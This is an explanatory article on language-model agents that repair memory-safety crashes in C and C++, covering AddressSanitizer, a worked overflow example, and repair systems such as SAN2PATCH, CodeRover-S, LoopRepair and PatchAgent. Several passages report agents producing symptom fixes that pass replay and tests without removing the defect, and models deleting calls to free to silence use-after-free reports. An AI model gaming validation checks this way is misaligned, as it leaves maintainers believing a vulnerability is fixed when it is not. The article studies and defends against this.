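# How language-model agents repair memory-safety crashes in C and C++

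## Memory-safety crashes and the repair loop

C and C++ leave memory management to the programmer. A program allocates a block of memory, keeps the block's address in a pointer, and reads and writes through that pointer. Neither language checks that an access falls inside the block or that the block still exists. A memory-safety crash is a crash caused by reading, writing or freeing memory incorrectly. These mistakes are also a common source of security holes, since an attacker who controls what a program writes past the end of a block can sometimes take over the program.

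Finding memory-safety bugs has been largely automatic for years, but fixing them has mostly remained manual. Repair agents now take on this work. A repair agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop to read code, edit it and test the result. It starts with a crash report and an input that triggers the crash, and normally stops once the program runs cleanly on that input. A clean run doesn't prove that the bug is fixed, because an edit can prevent the crash without correcting the underlying mistake.

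### Kinds of crash

A C program keeps its data in three places. Global variables exist for the whole run. Local variables are stored on the stack, in a frame that lasts until their function returns. Data whose size is known only at run time usually goes on the heap, where `malloc` allocates blocks and `free` releases them. A buffer overflow is an access outside a block, usually past its end. It is called a heap, stack or global buffer overflow, depending on where the block is.

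In a use-after-free, the program frees a heap block and later reads or writes it through an old pointer. By then, another part of the program may be using that memory. A double free is a second `free` on the same block, which can corrupt the allocator's records. A null dereference is an access through a pointer that holds address zero, typically because an earlier call failed and the code didn't check for the failure. The operating system normally blocks access to that address, so the program crashes immediately.

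The other errors often do not stop the program. A write just past a block of memory may land in padding and have no visible effect, or it may change a value that a different function reads much later. The failure then appears far from the mistake, or only on some machines.

### How AddressSanitizer catches an invalid access

A sanitizer is a set of checks compiled into a program. The checks stop the program at the first invalid memory operation and print a report. The usual sanitizer for C and C++ is AddressSanitizer (ASan), and the Linux kernel has a counterpart called KASAN. ASan relies on a compact record of which bytes the program may access, as Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues describe in *AddressSanitizer*.

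That record is the shadow memory. ASan sets aside one-eighth of the address space for it, one shadow byte for every eight bytes of ordinary memory. The shadow byte for an address `Addr` sits at

`(Addr >> 3) + Offset`

which is the address divided by eight, plus a constant that depends on the platform. A shadow value of 0 means that the program may use all eight bytes. A value *k* from 1 to 7 means that it may use only the first *k*. A negative value puts all eight off limits, and different negative values stand for different reasons. In front of each access the compiler inserts a test. For an access of one, two or four bytes, the program stops if the shadow value *k* is not zero and

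`(Addr & 7) + AccessSize > k`

where `Addr & 7` is the position of the address within its group of eight.

ASan replaces `malloc` with a version that leaves a red zone, a strip of forbidden memory, on each side of every heap block. It also puts red zones around stack and global variables. Without these gaps, the test would miss most overflows, because the byte after one block would be a valid byte of the next. ASan also replaces `free` with a version that marks the whole block as forbidden and places it in quarantine, a queue that holds a fixed amount of memory, so that `malloc` won't reuse the block soon. An access through an old pointer then hits forbidden memory. Both functions record the chain of calls that led to them for the report.

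ASan raises almost no false alarms, but it misses some errors. An overflow that skips past the red zone can land in another live block and pass ASan's check. ASan also misses a use-after-free once enough later frees have pushed the block out of quarantine. Trail of Bits' *Understanding AddressSanitizer* (2024) points out that there are no red zones between the members of a structure or the elements of an array, so ASan doesn't detect an overflow from one field into its neighbour. These gaps matter for repair because the automatic checks on a patch rely on ASan reporting no errors.

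Serebryany and colleagues measured an average slowdown of 73% with ASan, and LLVM's *AddressSanitizer* manual now gives a typical factor of two, so developers use ASan in test builds and not in released software. The program exits at the first error by design, because memory corruption leaves its state inconsistent and any further reports could mislead. Each run exposes only one crash. If the same mistake can also cause errors elsewhere, they don't appear until the first crash no longer occurs.

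### A worked example

The code below handles an invented image format. A file starts with a width and a height, two bytes each, then a background colour and a flag for inverted colours. The parser allocates a canvas and fills it.

```c
 1  struct image { uint16_t width, height; size_t size; uint8_t *pixels; };
 2
 3  static void fill_row(struct image *img, size_t row, uint8_t colour) {
 4      size_t start = row * img->width;
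 5      for (size_t i = 0; i < img->width; i++)
 6          img->pixels[start + i] = colour;
 7  }
 8
 9  static void fill_canvas(struct image *img, uint8_t colour) {
10      for (size_t row = 0; row < img->height; row++)
11          fill_row(img, row, colour);
12  }
13
14  static void invert(struct image *img) {
15      size_t n = (size_t)img->width * img->height;
16      for (size_t i = 0; i < n; i++)
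17          img->pixels[i] = 255 - img->pixels[i];
18  }
19
20  int parse_image(struct image *img, const uint8_t *in) {
21      img->width  = in[0] | in[1] << 8;
22      img->height = in[2] | in[3] << 8;
23      uint16_t size = img->width * img->height;
24      img->pixels = malloc(size);
25      if (img->pixels == NULL) return -1;
26      img->size = size;
27      fill_canvas(img, in[4]);
28      if (in[5] == 1) invert(img);
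29      return 0;
30  }
```

The mistake is on line 23. The type `uint16_t` holds whole numbers up to 65,535, and larger results wrap around. The six-byte input `2C 01 DB 00 FF 00` specifies a width of 300, a height of 219, colour 255 and no inversion. The canvas needs 300 × 219 = 65,700 bytes, but `size` becomes 65,700 − 65,536 = 164. The program allocates 164 bytes, and two calls further down `fill_row` starts to write a 300-byte row. MITRE, which keeps a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, describes this pattern, in which a wrong size calculation yields a buffer smaller than the program expects and can lead to an out-of-bounds read or write.

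With ASan compiled in, the program stops at the 165th write. Bytes 160 to 167 of the canvas share one shadow byte with the value 4, because only the first four of them belong to the block. The write to byte 164 has position 4 and size 1, and 4 + 1 is greater than 4. A shortened report would look like this:

```
ERROR: AddressSanitizer: heap-buffer-overflow on address 0x6110000000e4
WRITE of size 1 at 0x6110000000e4 thread T0
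    #0 fill_row                 image.c:6
    #1 fill_canvas              image.c:11
    #2 parse_image              image.c:27
    #3 LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput   harness.c:5
0x6110000000e4 is located 0 bytes after 164-byte region
    [0x611000000040,0x6110000000e4)
allocated by thread T0 here:
    #0 malloc
    #1 parse_image              image.c:24
    #2 LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput   harness.c:5
```

The report begins with the error type and the access, a write of one byte. The numbered lines beneath are the crash stack, the chain of function calls active when the sanitizer stopped the program, with the innermost call first. Frame #0 gives the crash site, line 6 of `image.c`. The report then gives the position of the bad address relative to the nearest block, here directly after a block of 164 bytes. The last part is the allocation stack, the calls that were active when the program obtained that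 block. A use-after-free report also has a free stack, which leads to the line that released the block.

The crash report doesn't include line 23, the root cause, because it lists only the places where the program allocated, freed or touched the memory, not the code that first created the bad state. In this example, the two stacks at least lead into the right function, but in real crashes they often don't. Meta, describing its repair benchmark AutoPatchBench, observes that the program's state frequently goes wrong well before the crash, so the cause may not be in any function on the crash stack.

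### Fuzzing, and why the crashes pile up

Most of the crashes that repair agents work on come from fuzzing, which runs a program on many mutated inputs to find the ones that crash it. To connect the fuzzer to the code under test, developers write a harness, a short function that takes a string of bytes and passes it to that code. In the example, the harness passes the bytes to `parse_image`. `LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput`, at the bottom of both stacks, is the standard name for this entry point, as in Google's *Ideal integration with OSS-Fuzz*. When the sanitizer stops the program, the fuzzer saves the input as the PoC (proof-of-concept) input, which anyone can replay to reproduce the crash. The term in Google's *Glossary* is "reproducer".

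OSS-Fuzz, a free service Google launched in 2016, does this continuously for open-source projects. Google says the service had helped find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs by May 2025. It covered 1,311 projects in September 2025, according to *Does Programming Language Matter?* (2026).

Many of the reports get quick attention. *Raise or Check?* (2026) cites a median of about two days from detection to fix. But the tail is long. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of language models in vulnerability research, give figures up to 2021: maintainers fixed 16,952 of 23,907 OSS-Fuzz reports within 90 days, or 71%. The 90 days matter because, under Google's *Bug Disclosure Guidelines*, a report then becomes public whether or not a fix exists. (An older study that Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Fixing Security Vulnerabilities with Agentic AI in OSS-Fuzz*, cite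 has only 10% of bugs missing the deadline. The two figures probably count different sets of reports.)

OSS-Fuzz is also the favourable case, because its projects chose to take part. Lbath and colleagues found that when a finder sends reports in bulk to outside maintainers, between 5% and 26% of the reported bugs are fixed, though the programmes differ in too many ways for the manner of reporting alone to explain this. Meanwhile, CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, gained 89,749 records from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025.

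Agents could help shorten the wait for a first patch. *SoK: From Finding to Deployment* (2026) found that, for bugs in the Linux kernel, an average of 51% of the time from first crash to confirmed fix passes before anyone posts one. Since July 2026, Google's OSS-Fuzz has attached patches from an agent called CodeMender to eligible reports of memory-safety bugs in C and C++ projects. Kilian and Ingram (2026), who announced the change in *From Finding to Fixing*, cite the load on maintainers as the reason. For now, Google engineers read each patch before it goes out.

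The same stream of crashes supplies most of the research data. *ARVO* (Mei, Del Castillo and colleagues, 2026) packages 6,138 old OSS-Fuzz vulnerabilities from 311 projects so that a researcher can rebuild and crash each one again with one command. Where possible, it also includes the developers' own fix, which can serve as the reference patch that a study compares with an agent's patch. The work also uncovered over 300 vulnerabilities that OSS-Fuzz had recorded as fixed but nobody had ever patched, which shows that an automatic system can wrongly count a missing crash as a repair even when no model is involved.

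### Repair before agents

Researchers were trying to automate this step long before language models could write code. GenProg, from around 2009, copied, deleted and swapped statements at random, kept the variants that passed more tests, and combined and changed those to make new ones. Template-based tools narrowed the search to edits that programmers often make, such as inserting a bounds check or a null check. ExtractFix, a constraint-based tool, derived a logical condition that the program must satisfy to avoid the crash, carried it back to a possible fix location, and solved for a code change that guarantees it. In *Examining Zero-Shot Vulnerability Repair with Large Language Models*, Pearce, Tan and colleagues (2021) cut out the code around a known bug, marked the faulty lines in a comment, and had models such as OpenAI's Codex continue the text. The models together repaired 8 of 12 real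 vulnerabilities, while ExtractFix repaired 10. A repair counted if the program passed its tests and no longer crashed on the PoC input. Of the models' 19,600 candidate patches, 982 met this standard. The researchers had also told the models where to edit, using the location of the developers' own fix. After reading a selection of the passing patches, they suspected that most of the successes were not reasonable fixes.

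### One run of the loop

An agent has to find the place itself. The search for the code that has to change is localisation, and in most systems it takes up the early tool calls. Suppose that an agent receives the report above, the source code, the PoC input, a build command and the project's tests. A straightforward run could go like this:

1. The agent reads `fill_row`, the function at the crash site. The loop runs up to the image's width, and nothing in it depends on the size of the buffer.
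2. It looks up the caller, `fill_canvas`, which goes through the rows one by one. If width and height are right, this code is right.
3. It moves one caller further up, to `parse_image`, which is also on the allocation stack. Line 24 allocates `size` bytes, and line 23 computes `size` as a 16-bit number.
4. It prints the bytes of the PoC input and gets a width of 300 and a height of 219. The product is 65,700, while the block in the report has 164 bytes. The difference is 65,536, or 2 to the power of 16.
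5. The model writes down a hypothesis: the product wraps around, so the canvas is too small.
6. It replaces line 23 with `size_t bytes = (size_t)img->width * img->height;` and changes line 24 to allocate `bytes`.
7. The build fails. Line 26 still refers to `size`, which no longer exists, and the compiler's message goes back to the model.
8. The agent corrects line 26, and the program builds.
9. It replays the PoC input. No crash.
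10. It runs the tests, which pass, and it submits the patch.

Steps 7 to 10 are validation, the automatic checks on a patch. They include at least a rebuild and a replay of the PoC input, and often tests and further fuzzing.

An agent could guess that 16 bits are too few without looking at the input, but the match in step 4 between the number of missing bytes and 65,536 comes close to confirming it. The cast in step 6 is easy to overlook, but without it, common compilers would compute the product as a signed 32-bit number, which is too small for the largest images the format allows, and the patch would leave a rarer form of the same bug.

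The step from 7 to 8 separates a loop from the single completions of 2021. Meta's baseline patch generator is a simple example. It has no search tools, so it gives the model every function on the crash stack and requests a new version of one of them. It then builds the program and replays the input. If either step fails, it sends the model the error message and requests another version. After five attempts in one conversation, it starts a new one to keep the model from repeating a wrong approach. With Llama 4 Maverick, a 2025 model, this generator produced 73 patches that stopped the crash. Of these, 44 came at the first attempt, and the other 29 needed the error feedback or a new conversation.

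### Two patches that pass

The same agent could have stopped after step 1. `fill_row` writes past the end of the buffer, the structure has a field with the buffer's size, and one more condition on line 5 prevents the bad write:

```c
 5      for (size_t i = 0; i < img->width && start + i < img->size; i++)
```

This patch builds, and on the PoC input the loop now ends after 164 pixels and the program exits normally. The project's tests also pass if they use only small images, which is likely for tests written before anyone knew about the crash. The guard on line 5 and the wider type on line 23 do equally well on every check in the run above.

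Changing the last byte of the input from `00` to `01` sets the flag, so after filling the canvas the parser calls `invert`, which goes through all 65,700 pixels specified by the width and height. With the guard in place, the block still has only 164 bytes, and ASan reports a heap buffer overflow on line 17. With the corrected size computation, ASan reports no error. A mutated PoC input like this one, which triggers a crash by a different path, is called a variant input. With the guard, `parse_image` also returns success for an image whose canvas lacks 65,536 of its pixels, a fault that no sanitizer will detect.

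The guard is a symptom fix, which stops the observed crash but leaves the defect in place. The corrected computation is a root-cause fix, which removes the defect where the bad state arises. Both are plausible patches, meaning that they pass every automatic check used in a given study. Zhang and colleagues count a patch as plausible if the program compiles and the PoC input no longer triggers the bug. Pearce and colleagues also required the project's tests to pass, so the two studies' success rates are not directly comparable. Lbath and colleagues require more of a correct patch, which must pass the PoC input and the tests and also remove the root cause without breaking the software.

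Agents can be drawn to symptom fixes because the crash stack begins at the crash site, a guard there is often a single line, and it passes the replay immediately. How often they make such fixes varies greatly with the model and the checks. In Meta's 2025 trial, Gemini 1.5 Pro stopped about 61% of the crashes, but only 5% of all the crashes got a patch that also passed ten minutes of fuzzing and a comparison of the program's internal state with the developers' fix.

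Some patches are hard to classify. Suppose the agent had kept the 16-bit size and made `parse_image` reject any image of more than 65,535 pixels. Neither input would crash the program, and the program could never create an undersized canvas, so the patch would remove the memory error at its source. Whether this is a good fix depends on whether the format is meant to allow large images, which can't be determined from the report or the PoC input. Comparing the patch with a reference patch does not always settle the question either. When Zhang and colleagues read agents' patches by hand, they found that some correct ones differed from the developers' fix, typically because the agent had repaired the faulty code directly, while the developers had rejected the bad input earlier.

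## SAN2PATCH, CodeRover-S and LoopRepair: what the model is shown before it edits

In the run above, the agent reached line 23 because it kept reading past the crash site and decoded the PoC input. A model that starts with different information may look elsewhere. Three systems from 2024 and 2025 differ in what they show the model before it edits. SAN2PATCH gives the model the sanitizer report and the source code. CodeRover-S first runs the PoC input and adds the names of functions missing from the crash stack. LoopRepair chooses the lines the model should look at through a much heavier analysis that traces the crash back to the input bytes.

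### SAN2PATCH: the report and the source

Kim, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Logs In, Patches Out*, designed SAN2PATCH to work without program analysis, which they consider too costly and too dependent on experts for everyday use. SAN2PATCH uses the PoC input only to test patches. The model goes through four fixed stages. It works out what kind of error the report describes (comprehension), picks the code to change (localisation), and chooses a fix strategy. It writes code only in the last stage, patch generation.

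The stages form a tree, following a technique called tree-of-thoughts prompting. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates it with the puzzle of making 24 from the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13. At each step, the model proposes three continuations and rates each as sure, maybe or impossible. The surrounding program drops the poor ones and asks the model to continue from the best. A branch that starts with 13 − 9 = 4 can continue with 10 − 4 = 6 and end with 4 × 6 = 24. A branch that fails uses a few model calls, and the search continues from another.

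In SAN2PATCH, the branches are different locations and patches, according to Zhang and colleagues. One wrong guess about the location therefore doesn't make the whole run fail. But branching only helps if the branches differ, and *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports that they tend to have similar content, even at settings that make the model's output more random.

For the worked example, the model would have the crash stack, the allocation stack and the figure of 164 bytes, but not the width and height in the file, so it couldn't compare 65,700 with 164. A good tree would still contain the right answer. One branch might start at line 5 and add a guard, another might widen the type on line 23, and a third might reject large images. All three patches would pass a replay of the PoC input, and nothing in the report would show that the wider type is the better fix. The choice depends on how well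 the model understands the code, which is presumably why Kim and colleagues found that SAN2PATCH did worse without its comprehension or fix-strategy stage.

The main test used VulnLoc, a benchmark of old vulnerabilities in open-source C projects such as the image library LibTIFF. With GPT-4o, SAN2PATCH repaired 31 of 39 vulnerabilities (79.5%), including 81.8% of the buffer overflows. ExtractFix repaired 43%. VulnFix, which infers conditions at possible fix locations by altering the program's state, repaired 51%.

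The rate fell to 63% on 27 newer bugs, where an attempt cost $0.48 and a patch took less than nine minutes. The newer bugs may be harder, or GPT-4o may have seen some of the older fixes in training. On both sets, a patch had to stop the crash and pass functional tests to count as a success. Kim and colleagues also provide criteria for reviewing the passing patches by hand, but the success count in their reproduction guide comes from the automatic tests. The 79.5% is therefore probably a rate of plausible patches.

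### CodeRover-S: functions the crash stack leaves out

CodeRover-S adapts AutoCodeRover, an agent for fixing bugs that people report on GitHub. AutoCodeRover's model looks up classes and functions by name, using search tools that run on a parsed form of the code. Once it has retrieved enough code, it lists the places that look faulty. A separate step writes a patch for them, and a review step runs a test and sends back suggestions. GitHub reports rarely include a runnable test, so AutoCodeRover has to write its own.

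Fuzzing, by contrast, always provides a PoC input to test with, but the report has no plain-language description, only an error type and some stack traces. The first version of CodeRover-S, in *Fixing Security Vulnerabilities with AI in OSS-Fuzz* (2024), used the PoC input to check patches. The later version by Zhang and colleagues also uses it to find places to search.

They explain the need for this with a bug in Kamailio, an internet telephony server. ASan stopped the program at a one-byte read past the end of a heap block, in `q_memchr`. The developers fixed a different function, `skip_name`, which skips the name before a contact address. They made it stop at a semicolon as well as a colon. `skip_name` had returned before the crash, so it wasn't on the crash stack, and an agent that starts from the stack has no obvious reason to look at `skip_name`.

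To recover such functions, CodeRover-S builds the program with a hook at the entry and exit of every function. It runs the PoC input, and the hooks log each caller and callee as a pair of memory addresses. Standard debugging tools turn the addresses into function names, files and line numbers. The result is a dynamic call graph, a record of the calls made during this run. CodeRover-S then appends the functions in the graph that are not on the crash stack to the report as "other functions executed by the bug-triggering input".

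In the worked example, this list would be empty because the PoC input runs only the harness, `parse_image`, `fill_canvas` and `fill_row`, which are all on the crash stack already. If the multiplication on line 23 were in a helper called `canvas_size`, that helper would return before the call to `malloc`. It would then be missing from both the crash stack and the allocation stack, but CodeRover-S's list would include it.

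Zhang and colleagues made two more additions. Once the agent has chosen a function to edit, CodeRover-S lists the variables available there with their types, because models often make up the names of structure fields and the patch then fails to compile. If no patch passes, the next round starts with a summary of the failed locations and patches and a request to try something else. CodeRover-S runs at most three rounds.

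The type list could help with line 23. For `parse_image`, it would show a local `size` of type `uint16_t` near a structure field `size` of type `size_t`, and that mismatch is the bug. For `fill_row`, it would show the field `img->size`, which the one-line guard needs. The list makes either patch easier to write, so the result depends largely on which function the agent has already picked.

The test set was a random sample of 588 bugs from ARVO. Zhang and colleagues replaced any program that took more than 15 minutes to compile. With o3-mini, CodeRover-S produced plausible patches for 359 of them, or 61.1%, with a rebuild and a replay as the only checks. They compared it with two other tools:

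- Agentless is a general repair system with a fixed sequence of localisation, repair and validation. They rewrote parts of it for C and C++ and gave it the same model, report and PoC input. It produced plausible patches for 229 bugs (39.0%), and CodeRover-S had also patched 193 of those.
- VulMaster is a smaller language model trained on pairs of vulnerable and repaired code. It normally needs to know where to edit, so they gave it the five lines most associated with the crash when they compared the crashing run with clean ones. It produced a single plausible patch, which deleted a function call.

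VulMaster's result is relevant to the older studies in this field, many of which gave the tool the correct location. Agentless is the closer comparison, but it was not designed for security bugs.

### LoopRepair: following the input bytes

A list of executed functions can run to hundreds of names, most of them unrelated to the crash. LoopRepair, which Ye, Sun and colleagues (2025) present in *Well Begun is Half Done*, starts instead from the lines that handled the data that caused the crash. It finds these lines with CrashAnalysis, a component reused from CrashRepair. *Vulnerability Repair via Concolic Execution and Code Mutations*, by Shariffdeen, Timperley and colleagues (2024), presents CrashRepair, a repair tool that doesn't use a language model.

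CrashAnalysis combines two techniques, one of which is taint tracking. Taint tracking labels data that comes from the input and copies the label to every value computed from it. In the worked example, bytes 0 to 3 of the file taint `width` and `height`, which in turn taint `size` and the loop limits. The colour byte taints only the pixels.

Symbolic execution also records how each value depends on the input by treating the input as unknowns and keeping a formula for every variable. If the width is W and the height is H, then after line 23 `size` has the formula (W × H) mod 65,536. The formula makes the wraparound explicit, which ASan's report does not.

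Full symbolic execution follows both sides of every branch that depends on the input, so the number of paths quickly becomes unmanageable. CrashAnalysis avoids this with concolic (concrete and symbolic) execution, which follows only the path the PoC input takes and keeps the real values, here 300 and 219, alongside the formulas. CrashAnalysis uses an extended version of the symbolic execution engine KLEE.

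When KLEE detects the invalid access, CrashAnalysis writes down a condition that would have prevented it, the crash-free constraint. There is a template for each type of error. For an access past the end of a block it is

`p + sizeof(*p) ≤ base(p) + size(p)`

where `p` is the address of the access, and `base(p)` and `size(p)` are the start and length of the block. The tool then goes back through the run, looks for lines that handled the same tainted data, and tries to restate the constraint in the variables available at each of them. A solver checks whether two expressions always have the same value, so that one can replace the other.

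Shariffdeen and colleagues show how this works on a bug in LibTIFF. A function reads an image strip by strip and moves a pointer forward by `bytes_read` each time. In the crashing run, `bytes_read` is −1, so the pointer moves to just before the buffer, and the program later crashes in a copying function. The constraint at the crash is that the pointer must not lie before the start of its block. The tool finds 35 candidate lines in four functions. At the line that moves the pointer, the constraint becomes `0 <= bytes_read`. The developers made their fix at this line, moving the pointer by the fixed strip size instead. In the crashing run, 177 distinct lines of code lie between the line they fixed and the crash.

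Deriving the constraints by hand for the image parser gives a weaker result. At the crash site, the constraint is `start + i < img->size`, the same guard as in the symptom fix. Further back, at line 24, it becomes `164 < size`, because the failing write was to index 164. That line is next to the root cause, but the condition is far too weak, because the canvas needs 65,700 bytes and a constraint derived from one bad write covers only that write. So the analysis helps find where the problem might be, but it is a poor guide to what the code should do there.

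LoopRepair mostly uses it to decide where to edit. The prompt that Ye and colleagues print contains one function, its suspect lines, and a list of lines to edit, but no constraint. It also includes two solved examples of the same class of weakness. A separate model call predicts the lines to edit, since these are often not the suspect lines. In two collections of real fixes, 54% and 60% of the fixes changed the code in more than one place. For example, widening the type on line 23 also requires changes to lines 24 and 26.

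The model writes five candidate patches. LoopRepair builds them and runs them on the PoC input and on some extra inputs from a fuzzer, and it stops at the first patch that passes. If all of them fail, it picks the most promising one and improves it, for up to three rounds in total. To pick it, LoopRepair repeats the taint analysis on each failed patch. It throws out any patch whose crash is now of a different type or in a different place, and ranks the others by

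`executed statements in the taint trace / total number of statements`

The idea is that if the bad input has to get through more statements than before, the patch is at least interfering with it.

Adding the constraints to the prompt may not help. *Agent That Debugs* (2025) describes a case in which GPT-4 received a constraint from ExtractFix, misread it, and concluded that the vulnerable code was fine. The paper also describes repeated symbolic execution as too slow for an agent that keeps choosing new lines to inspect.

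*ContraFix* (2026) uses concrete values instead. It mutates the PoC input to get some runs that crash and some that don't, then compares the program's state at the same lines. For the image parser, lowering the height from 219 to 218 prevents the crash. The canvas then needs 65,400 bytes, and `size` is 65,400. At height 219, `size` is 164. These two values at line 24 point to the root cause much more directly than `164 < size` does.

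### How much the extra context was worth

LoopRepair has the clearest evidence that location matters. With GPT-4o mini, it produced 27 plausible patches for 40 bugs, mostly from VulnLoc, and volunteer reviewers judged 15 of the patches correct, meaning equivalent to the developers' fix. It correctly patched 12 of the 19 bugs for which the predicted edit location was right, but only 3 of the 21 for which it was wrong. Bugs that are easy to locate may also be easy to fix, so this difference can't be attributed entirely to location. The 40 bugs are also a favourable selection, since the full set had 53 and Ye and colleagues left out 13 for which the localiser had produced no result.

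CrashRepair had the same localiser and also reached 27 plausible patches, but only 5 were correct. So the language model added a lot, although it did not produce deeper repairs. Of LoopRepair's 27 plausible patches, 23 insert a new `if` block and the other 4 tighten an existing condition. When the location was right but the patch was wrong, the usual reason was an incomplete condition. The ranking accounts for much of LoopRepair's success, since without it the system made 19 plausible and 7 correct patches. But it probably also encourages added checks over repairs such as changing `uint16_t` to `size_t`, which adds no statement. Ye and colleagues explain that the ranking works well because a new `if` block raises the score.

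For CodeRover-S, the extra context made less difference. Zhang and colleagues switched off its additions on a random 30% of their bugs, this time with Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Version | Model | Plausible | Did not compile |
|---|---|---|---|
| All additions | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.8% | 1.1% |
| Without the call graph | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.1% | 2.8% |
| Without call graph, types and feedback | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.7% | 5.1% |
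| All additions | o3-mini | 61.6% | 1.7% |

Adding the call graph solved roughly three more of the sample's approximately 177 bugs, a difference that could easily be chance. All the additions together solved about nine more, and switching from a January 2025 model to a June 2025 model solved about eighteen more. The Kamailio bug illustrates the problem well, but either such bugs are uncommon in the sample or a name in a list is not enough to solve them.

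These percentages are also weak evidence that the patches fix root causes. Zhang and colleagues read 88 of the plausible patches and judged 40 correct, and 13 were equivalent to the developers' fix. Some of the incorrect patches handled only the case in the PoC input, and others made unrelated changes to the program's logic. A much larger share of LoopRepair's patches, 15 of 27, were equivalent to the developers' fix, but the bugs and the reviewers were different.

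CodeRover-S also tried 45 unfixed OSS-Fuzz bugs. It found plausible patches for 33, of which the researchers considered 12 correct. Three of those 12 bugs had been fixed in the meantime, so the researchers submitted nine patches, and maintainers merged five. They also tested whether Claude Sonnet 4 could tell the correct patches from the incorrect ones. It approved all 12 correct patches but also 9 of the 21 incorrect ones.

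All of these scores are now out of date, since GPT-4o was released in May 2024 and GPT-4o mini in July 2024. It isn't clear that a better model always helps. Kim and colleagues report that SAN2PATCH improved with more advanced models, but LoopRepair made only 9 plausible patches with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a third of the number it made with the much cheaper GPT-4o mini. Ye and colleagues suspect gaps in Claude's training data, but a prompt tuned to a different model would also explain the result.

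*P2Patch* (2026) reran SAN2PATCH with Claude Haiku 4.5 and tested the patches with exploits that SAN2PATCH had not seen during repair. On 33 bugs, SAN2PATCH scored 0.61 out of 1 for blocking these exploits, against 0.92 for P2Patch's own system, which attacks its patches and corrects them before it finishes. Even with a newer model, many of SAN2PATCH's patches left other ways to trigger the bug. The two systems differ in both their inputs and their checks, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of what the model read at the start.

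## PatchAgent: letting the model look up code and test its own patches

In *PATCHAGENT*, Yu, Guo and colleagues (2025) give the model a sanitizer report and three tools. The model decides what to read, when to write a patch and what to do if the patch fails, much as in the ten-step run on the image parser. Unlike PatchAgent, CodeRover-S and LoopRepair run the program and analyse it before the model edits anything, and SAN2PATCH leads the model through fixed stages.

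### The three tools

`viewcode` takes a file name and a range of line numbers and returns those lines. `find_definition` takes the name of a variable, function or type and a position in the code that uses it. It returns the file and line of the definition but not the code itself, so the model usually needs another `viewcode` call to read the definition.

`validate` takes a patch in diff format, which gives line numbers and a few unchanged surrounding lines for each block of changes. The tool applies the patch, builds the program, replays the PoC input and runs the project's own tests. If a step fails, the model gets the result and can revise the patch or go back to reading code. When a round uses up its budget, the agent starts a new one with an empty conversation.

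A patch can silence errors such as use-after-free and double free by deleting the call to `free`. The block then stays allocated, so no later access to it is invalid. Yu and colleagues saw models do this, so for these errors `validate` also runs LeakSanitizer, a companion to ASan that reports memory a program never frees, and rejects any patch that adds a leak. This rules out one kind of symptom fix, but there is no similar check for a guard at the crash site.

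### What a language server can find

PatchAgent's `find_definition` tool uses clangd, a language server for C and C++. Code editors use language servers to jump from a name to its definition. PatchAgent also records the project's compile commands so that clangd parses the code with the same settings as the compiler.

This is more precise than a text search. Line 26 of the image parser is `img->size = size;`, and a search for `size` returns every line with that word. Given a line and column, clangd resolves the first `size` to the structure field on line 1 and the second to the 16-bit variable on line 23, where the bug is.

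But clangd reads source code without running the program. C programs often call functions indirectly, through pointers whose values are set at run time. Clangd can find where the code declares such a pointer, but it usually can't determine which function the pointer pointed to in the crashing run.

Because of this limit, PatchAgent failed to repair a heap overflow in mruby, an implementation of the Ruby language. The faulty function was called indirectly and did not appear on the crash stack. With each of the five models that Yu and colleagues tried, PatchAgent reached the line that makes the call but got no further. CodeRover-S's log of executed functions should contain the faulty function's name.

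### A wasm3 crash, call by call

A bug in wasm3, which runs WebAssembly programs, shaped PatchAgent's design. Each WebAssembly instruction has a number called an opcode. The function `GetOpInfo` turns an opcode into a pointer to an entry in the `c_operations` table without checking that the entry exists. Computing a bad pointer doesn't access memory, so ASan stops the program only when the caller reads through the pointer. By then `GetOpInfo` has returned, so it is missing from the crash stack, like the faulty function in the Kamailio bug.

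Yu and colleagues first tried a plain agent with only the three tools. The model viewed three lines around the crash site, looked up the pointer, and viewed the line that sets it, which calls `GetOpInfo`. It never looked up `GetOpInfo`. Instead, it made the caller reject opcodes above a maximum, and the patch failed validation. Further attempts produced similar patches. The idea was close, but the model would have had to read `GetOpInfo` to learn that wasm3's opcodes fall into two ranges, each with its own table, and that no single maximum separates the valid ones from the invalid ones.

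The full version of PatchAgent collects the missing information in four calls:

1. `viewcode` on line 608 of `m3_compile.c`, the crash site, returns the code that reads through a pointer called `info`.
2. `find_definition` for `info` returns line 101 of the same file.
3. `viewcode` on line 101 shows that `info` comes from `GetOpInfo(opcode)`.
4. `find_definition` for `GetOpInfo` returns line 155 of `m3_compile.h`.

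The model makes only the first call. The program around it makes the other three automatically and returns all the results at once.

A human expert who repaired the same bug took this route and then read the body of `GetOpInfo`. According to the ASan report, the bad address was 88 bytes past the end of `c_operations`, the table that `GetOpInfo` computes its pointer from. The expert added a bounds check before that computation, and the patch passed the replay and the tests. This is a root-cause fix, since the bad pointer never comes into existence. (The check as printed compares the opcode with the table's size in bytes, which is too generous. The working version presumably uses the number of entries.)

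Yu and colleagues describe one of PatchAgent's successes in less detail. In gpac, a multimedia framework, the program freed an object through one reference and kept using it through another. PatchAgent recognised that the references were related and added validity checks to three functions, which now return null or an error code if a check fails. Judging by this description, the program can still free an object that another part of the code refers to, so the patch may treat the symptom thoroughly without fixing the cause.

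### Four corrections to the plain agent

Yu and colleagues compared the plain agent's run with the expert's and added four mechanisms, each aimed at a weakness they had seen.

**Auto correction** repairs the arguments of tool calls, because the models often got numbers wrong. For `viewcode`, the usual mistake was a range too narrow to be useful. If the model asks for lines *l* up to but not including *r*, and that is fewer than a threshold of *n* lines, PatchAgent adds

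`(n − (r − l)) / 2`

lines at each end. With a threshold of 11, for example, a request for lines 21 to 23 becomes a request for lines 17 to 27. For `find_definition`, the model has to supply an exact row and column. If they are wrong, PatchAgent searches the code the model has viewed, starting with the most recent piece, and picks the occurrence of the name closest to the given position.

A diff passed to `validate` won't apply if its line numbers are wrong. The unchanged and deleted lines in each block show what the original code should look like, so PatchAgent looks for the passage in the file that matches them with the fewest character edits. It then corrects the line numbers and the surrounding lines to match that passage.

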